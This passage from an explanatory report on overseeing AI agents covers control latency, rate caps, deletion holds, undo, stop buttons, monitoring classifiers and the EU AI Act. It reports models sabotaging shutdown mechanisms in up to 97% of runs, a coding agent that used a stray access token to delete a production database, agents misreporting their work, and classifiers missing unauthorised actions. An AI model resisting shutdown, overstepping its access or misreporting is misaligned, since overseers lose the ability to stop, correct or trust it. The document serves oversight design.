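For an AI agent, the counterpart is a standing limit, a rule that the software applies to every action. For example, it might let an agent archive emails but not delete them, or make it ask before deleting more than 20. The second rule adds a ceiling to the formula for control latency:

N = the smaller of L and r × delay

L is the limit, r is the number of changes per second, and the delay runs from the first mistake until the stop takes effect. With a limit of 20, the overseer who lost 48 emails in the earlier example would have lost only 20, even if she had been out of the room. Both L and r have to count emails or files, not tool calls.

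Where the limit is stored also matters. Rosenberg's sheets stayed in place whether or not anyone remembered them, but an instruction in a chat can be lost when the chat is summarized, as Summer Yue thought hers had been. The runtime can enforce a limit even if the instruction is no longer in the model's context, and so can the email service if the agent's account has no permission to delete.

*Task-State Governance* proposes a way to check such limits when an agent operates other programs. Its software first records what the agent must change and what must stay the same. A separate verifier then inspects the program again to check both, without relying on the agent's account of its work. For the email agent, it might confirm that the receipts are in the archive and the invoices are still in the inbox.

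Limits fail when nobody has foreseen the problem. A ban on deleting doesn't stop an agent from archiving the wrong emails or sending an embarrassing reply. People may also turn off a limit that often gets in their way, as many Claude Code users have done with permission checks.

### Supervisory control

In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control of remote machines. The operator gives the machine a goal, such as picking up a block, and the machine uses its own sensors to guide its movements, so it can correct small errors without waiting for a signal to travel to the operator and back.

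Ferrell's equation for move-and-wait shows how much time this can save. In the earlier example, five waits at a delay of 3.5 seconds stretched a 10-second task to 32 seconds. If the machine made four of the five corrections itself, the operator would wait only once and the task would take 17.2 seconds. This assumes that the machine works as quickly and accurately as the operator would without the delay.

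As Rosenberg notes, supervisory control works only for tasks that a machine can do by itself, not for those that need a person's own skill. The operator also loses awareness of detail because she no longer sees or feels each movement. Often that is the purpose. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people who use several automated processes lack the time and capacity to follow each one closely. This loss of awareness becomes harmful when something goes wrong, which is the out-of-the-loop problem described earlier.

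People who use AI agents already practise a form of supervisory control. "Sort out my inbox" is a goal, and the agent chooses the tool calls. What software designers can decide is where the person gets a chance to change direction. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that coding agents should divide their work at "control points", moments when a choice affects what follows. The user can redirect the work there, while the agent keeps control of the small steps in between. To measure how well an agent responds, they propose:

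S = average of sim(τ′, τ*)

Here τ′ is the sequence of actions after the user steps in, τ* is the sequence she intended, and sim measures how similar they are. An agent scores well if it changes course as she meant it to. The score doesn't include how long she waits, so it would need to be reported with control latency.

An agent can also pause at its control points. *Task-State Governance* cites Morae, a system that pauses web tasks so users can make critical choices themselves. Deciding where to pause is difficult because too many pauses cause approval fatigue, while too few leave long stretches of work unchecked. Wang and colleagues say that researchers still lack a principled way for agents to find the right points, and their paper proposes a research programme but does not test it.

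### Catching up with the agent

An overseer returning from another task needs to find out what changed before she can steer well. Agents usually provide a record of their reasoning and actions to help with this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of such records, in which people missed small but important errors when they read the usual long list of steps and summaries.

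The researchers then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A display like this could help people notice mistakes sooner that they would have found anyway, but it could also make them more confident when they miss a mistake.

Software can also show the result itself. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students managed a website's posts and users, some by hand and others with an AI assistant available. Whenever the assistant changed something, the website opened the relevant page so the student could check it. Students with the assistant clicked and scrolled less but did not finish faster. The website opened pages automatically for every student with the assistant, so the study can't show whether this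 helped them catch mistakes.

Neither paper tested a summary for someone returning to a running agent. Given how the students reacted to OpenClaw's unapproved email, such a summary should probably begin with actions that the overseer can't undo or that other people can see. The runtime should also compile the summary from its own log, because agents often misreport their work.

### Which intervention to use when

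Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much mental effort, especially planning, they require. The levels cover both continuous processes, such as driving, and separate decisions, such as ordering goods. The right-hand column below applies them to an agent that sorts email.

| Level | What the person does | Example with an email agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the work or rejects a decision, and lets the system resume later | Pause the archiving during a phone call |
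| 2 | Takes over for a while, or changes a single decision | Rewrite one step of the plan |
| 3 | Changes data or a rule for the current case | Treat receipts as invoices in this run |
| 4 | Changes something to see what happens | Try a new sorting rule on 20 emails and inspect the result |
| 5 | Changes a rule for a future period or type of case | Forbid deletions until she is back from holiday |
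| 6 | Changes several linked processes and allows for side effects | Hold the archiving until another agent has finished the accounts |

Herrmann derived these levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and hasn't tested them, but they suggest when an overseer could use each kind of intervention. While an agent is deleting two emails a second, the overseer has time for little more than the first level. She can do the planning that the higher levels need before the run or while the agent is waiting. A rule she sets in advance has no control latency in the cases it covers, because the software applies it before the agent acts.

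In Herrmann's scheme, an intervention is temporary. His example is truck drivers who switch off an automatic brake because it reacts to cars joining the motorway, and sometimes forget to switch it back on. A better button would suspend the brake for a set time and then restore it. Agent software could treat permissions the same way, so that "don't ask again" expires at the end of the task.

Herrmann recommends changing the system permanently if people keep making the same intervention. For example, an overseer who has told her agent in three separate runs to leave the invoices alone should make that instruction a standing limit, so that she doesn't have to send it in time during the fourth run.

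## What makes a stop or correction take effect in time?

A stop comes in time if the agent can do only a tolerable amount of harm before it works. Suppose N is the largest number of wrong actions an overseer can accept, r is the agent's actions per second and T is the total delay. The control latency formula then becomes a design rule:

r × T ≤ N

Designers can meet it by shortening T or capping r. They can also hold or reverse actions so that fewer do lasting harm.

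### Ten deletions and a 60-second response

Suppose an overseer can accept losing 10 emails, and her stop takes effect 60 seconds after the agent's first wrong deletion. An agent that deletes two emails a second would delete 120 in that time. To lose only 10 at that speed, she would have to cut the whole delay, including the time she takes to notice, to 5 seconds. Alternatively, the software could limit the agent to one deletion every 6 seconds.

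With a hold, the software moves each email to the trash immediately but waits 60 seconds before erasing it. Her stop cancels every erasure still pending. If the hold lasts H seconds, she permanently loses r × (T − H) emails, or none if H is at least T.

| Design | Lost if the stop takes 60 s | Lost if it takes 10 min | Time to delete 1,000 emails correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, 2 a second | 120 | 1,200 | 8 min 20 s |
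| One deletion every 6 s | 10 | 100 | 1 h 40 min |
| 60-second hold, 2 a second | 0 | 1,080 | 9 min 20 s |

The hold adds one minute, and the cap adds more than an hour and a half. But the hold gives little protection if she has gone to lunch, so designers should base its length on people's slow responses rather than their average ones.

A cap can be less disruptive if it allows 10 deletions in any 60 seconds instead of spacing them evenly. The limit on losses stays the same, and deleting eight emails takes 4 seconds. The software has to count back 60 seconds from each deletion, because a count that restarted every minute would let the agent delete 10 emails just before the restart and 10 just after. Subagents must also share one cap, or eight of them could delete 80 emails in that time. Like the standing limits described earlier, the cap has to count emails, not tool calls.

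### A stop that doesn't depend on the model

OpenClaw's /stop command bypasses the model, so it works regardless of what the model writes. An administrator can also withdraw the passwords and digital keys the agent uses to reach an email account or database. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that stops must rely on controls like these, which the agent can't alter, disable or get around.

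Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when they were instructed to allow the shutdown. Most resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing text that ranks above a user's messages. These situations were artificial, but in a benchmark of more realistic ones, models misbehaved to avoid shutdown in about 16% of cases.

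The consensus from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 includes a principle of interruptibility. Under this principle, people should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should not be able to tamper with the controls. Developers should build the stop outside the model's reasoning. Companies that deploy agents should decide how serious a problem must be before someone steps in, and whoever controls the agent's environment should be able to reverse the agent's effects there. The principle is advisory and sets no maximum delay.

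Stopping abruptly can also cause harm. Perez compares agents with chemical plants, which operators shut down in a fixed order because a sudden halt can release the heat and pressure the process contains. An agent that stops while moving customer records between two databases might leave some records in both and others in neither. A controlled stop would first finish or reverse the current transfer, which adds to T_effect.

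In many plants, a loss of power or signal also triggers the shutdown. An agent could likewise pause whenever it lost contact with its overseer's device. This would help if her phone lost its connection, but it would also interrupt jobs she meant to leave running overnight.

### Slowing, pausing and redirecting

Ending a run throws away good work if the problem turns out to be small. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework therefore recommends a "containment ladder", which starts by limiting the rate of tool calls and isolating sensitive resources, and reserves a permanent kill switch for critical cases. If software slowed the email agent to one deletion every 10 seconds at the first sign of trouble, the agent would delete only 6 emails in the next minute. A false alarm would delay the agent but wouldn't lose any work.

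Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI agents, offers several levels of intervention. In Inspect, a turn is one model call and the tool calls that follow it. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* describes these controls:

| Control | Effect | Needs support in the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| Typed message | Reaches the agent at the start of its next turn | Yes |
| Esc | Interrupts the model's writing or the current tool call, so the operator can send a new message | Yes |
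| Ctrl+L | Cancels the current tool call | No |
| Ctrl+N | Ends the test run | No |

An operator can watch an agent, cancel a tool call or end the run even if the agent's code doesn't support intervention, but she can't redirect the agent without that support. When she presses Esc, an agent with support receives a "cancelled" result for each unfinished tool call, followed by her message, so the model has a record of what didn't finish. UK AISI doesn't report measured delays for any of these controls.

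Having more controls can make it harder to choose one, which lengthens T_decide. An overseer who isn't sure what has gone wrong can pause first. While the agent is paused, r is zero, so she can take as long as she likes to decide whether to redirect it or end the run.

### Waiting periods before irreversible actions

In late April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent had run into a credential problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour crisis.

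Railway, the company that hosted the database, already held deletions for 48 hours when customers made them in its dashboard. But according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent its request directly to Railway's API, the interface for other programs, which carried out deletions immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour hold to the API, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports.

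A cap on the number of requests would not have helped, because a single request deleted the whole volume, and nobody could be expected to notice and stop it within nine seconds. The hold would have given PocketOS two days to respond, but it protected only customers who used the dashboard. The token also gave access to everything in the account, far more than the task needed.

Holds also have drawbacks. The host has to keep storing data its customer no longer wants, and someone who needs the data gone has to wait. A hold delays any later step that depends on the action. For example, an agent that has to email a supplier before placing an order can't continue while the email sits in an outbox. If nobody hears about a pending deletion, the hold only postpones the loss. Railway's experience is a single case, and the company hasn't published a comparison of losses with and without the hold.

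### Undo

Undoing an agent's work means reversing changes to both its context and the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but can reverse only some of the agent's changes to the world. If the software restores archived emails but not the context, the agent may still act as though the emails were in the archive. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores the context and the outside world together and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use when it tries again.

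Some systems record each action and undo the latest one first. If an agent renames a folder and then moves a file into it, the system moves the file back before restoring the folder's name. *POLAR* (2026) describes one such system, STRATUS, whose separate "undo agent" works through a stack of completed actions. POLAR itself plans the recovery steps in advance, so a person can inspect them before approving the action.

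Many actions cannot be fully undone. If an agent has sent the wrong invoice, it can send a correction, but the customer may already have paid. Restoring an agent can also cause new mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may repeat a request it has already sent, with slightly different wording, so that the server treats it as new. An agent that restarts after a payment could therefore pay twice. To avoid this, the software has to record which requests it has sent and, if the result is unclear, check with the payment service before trying again.

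Undo is still rare in research on agents that keep memory and state between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of it in only 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. Undoing outside effects, such as payments and deletions, was even rarer.

Software could choose a safeguard for each action based on how easily the action can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that tools declare in advance how reversible their actions are, using a shared set of classes. A runtime could then let an agent archive an email freely, but delay a deletion and ask the user before sending a payment. The evaluation did not rerun agents with these safeguards, so it doesn't show how much harm the safeguards would prevent.

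### Approval steps and agents that pause to ask

If an agent has to wait for approval before deleting emails, a slow answer delays the work but loses no emails. At 5 seconds each, the overseer would need about 83 minutes to approve 1,000 deletions. Approving them in batches of 10 would limit the risk of each decision to 10 emails, but she would still have 100 lists to read, and approval fatigue makes careful reading less likely.

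The agent can also decide when to ask a person a question. In Inspect, developers can give it one tool for asking questions and another for sending notifications. If the operator uses the recommended remote client and no connected client can display the question, the run waits until one can. Waiting is safe, but a question that arrives at midnight may delay the work until morning.

Claude Code combines both approaches. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This lets the user intervene even if the agent never detects that it needs help. If there is no user interface, Claude Code ends the session instead.

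Developers do some of their oversight before an agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set controls in advance and planned with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing the results.

### Human and automatic stops

The main argument for leaving stops to people is that they know what they meant. Anthropic examined cases in which its classifier had let an unwanted action through. Usually the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change but had not given it permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The user can judge from her own intentions whether she agreed to an action, and she can answer for that judgement afterwards.

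In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined over time. Even trained people with clear orders to stop may not do so. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to.

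Automatic checks are faster, but designers have to balance missed dangers against false alarms. Anthropic's classifier first applies a quick filter, then reasons at length about anything the filter flags:

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, and the second from only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. The reasoning step removes most false alarms but lets more unwanted actions through.

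Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the full check would catch about 8 and block about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six alarms would be false. Most of those 40 would cause little disruption, because a block only makes Claude try another way. They would disrupt the work much more if each one ended a run.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%, though a careful owner might catch more of the commands the classifier missed than these testers did.

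BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a harder test, in which the classifier did much worse. The tasks made it deliberately unclear what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). Some of the misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project. It still missed about 70% of unauthorised actions of the types it does check. BestHub's account is second-hand, but it suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how clear the user's permission is. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

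Some monitors try to predict violations. Perez cites one that detected 94.7% of them, an average of 3.7 steps in advance. At 13 seconds a step, the pace of the web agent described earlier, an overseer would get about 48 seconds' warning. At two actions a second, she would get less than two seconds, so only an automatic pause could take effect in time.

When an action is too fast for a person to stop, an automatic check has to act first. It can pause the agent or hold the action and let the overseer decide whether the action is what she wanted. A false alarm then delays the action, while any action the check misses goes ahead as it would have without the check.

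### Receipts for corrections

An overseer who has sent a correction needs to know whether it worked. A useful receipt would show when the runtime received her message, when the model received it and when the old work ended. It would also list any actions taken in between and anything still running. For example, it might show that archiving ended one second after her stop, two more emails were moved in that second and one background script is still running.

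Inspect comes close to this. It logs each operator message and interruption, and it tells connected programs when a turn starts, ends or is cancelled. Programs need these turn reports because the reply they get after sending a message arrives before the agent has acted on it.

The receipt also has to show separately whether the agent read the message and whether it obeyed. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini receive a halt message during a routine server check. The experiment measures whether the agent stops, whether its final answer mentions the halt and how many more commands it runs. An agent could mention the halt after running three more commands, or stop without mentioning it. The receipt should therefore come from the runtime's own log, as a catch-up summary should.

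A log takes little effort to keep, but a message about every stage could distract the overseer. It could also reassure her too early, as the network display may have done for the moon-robot drivers. A receipt should therefore make "received" look clearly different from "stopped".

### Article 14 and "The Law of Stop"

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provision sets no time limit. An agent that sorts someone's private email would probably not count as high-risk.

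Article 14 does not apply yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

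Perez argues that scholars of human oversight have concentrated on the supervisor's role and neglected the stop itself, treating it as one of her many functions. Perez wants the law to settle who may stop a system, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts, as well as what is technically possible. Article 14 requires the means to stop but leaves most of this open. Only seven of the 40 AI governance instruments Perez surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping.

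Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nothing stopped the system. This figure probably overstates how often stops fail, because an agent that someone stops before it does harm is unlikely to appear in an incident database. Many of the cases involved deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring rather than agents. The main obstacle in those cases was a lack of authority to intervene, whereas for agents and physical machines it was a lack of technical means.

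Even a simple stop button may go unused. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a Boston-area station, and people passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Much of the delay can therefore come before anyone touches the control, though two cases can't prove that the campaign made the difference.

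Clear authority could shorten the delay in companies too. California's refinery rules let any employee recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard, and let the operator in charge order one. A similar rule for AI companies would make clear whether the person who acknowledges an alert may stop the run herself. The published times don't show whether unclear authority contributed to OpenAI's slow stop in September.

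Letting anyone stop an agent also has risks. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. It should have verified his identity first. A mistaken pause is less dangerous, so a company could let any employee pause an agent but require proof of identity before anyone ends its run, deletes its files or changes its permissions.
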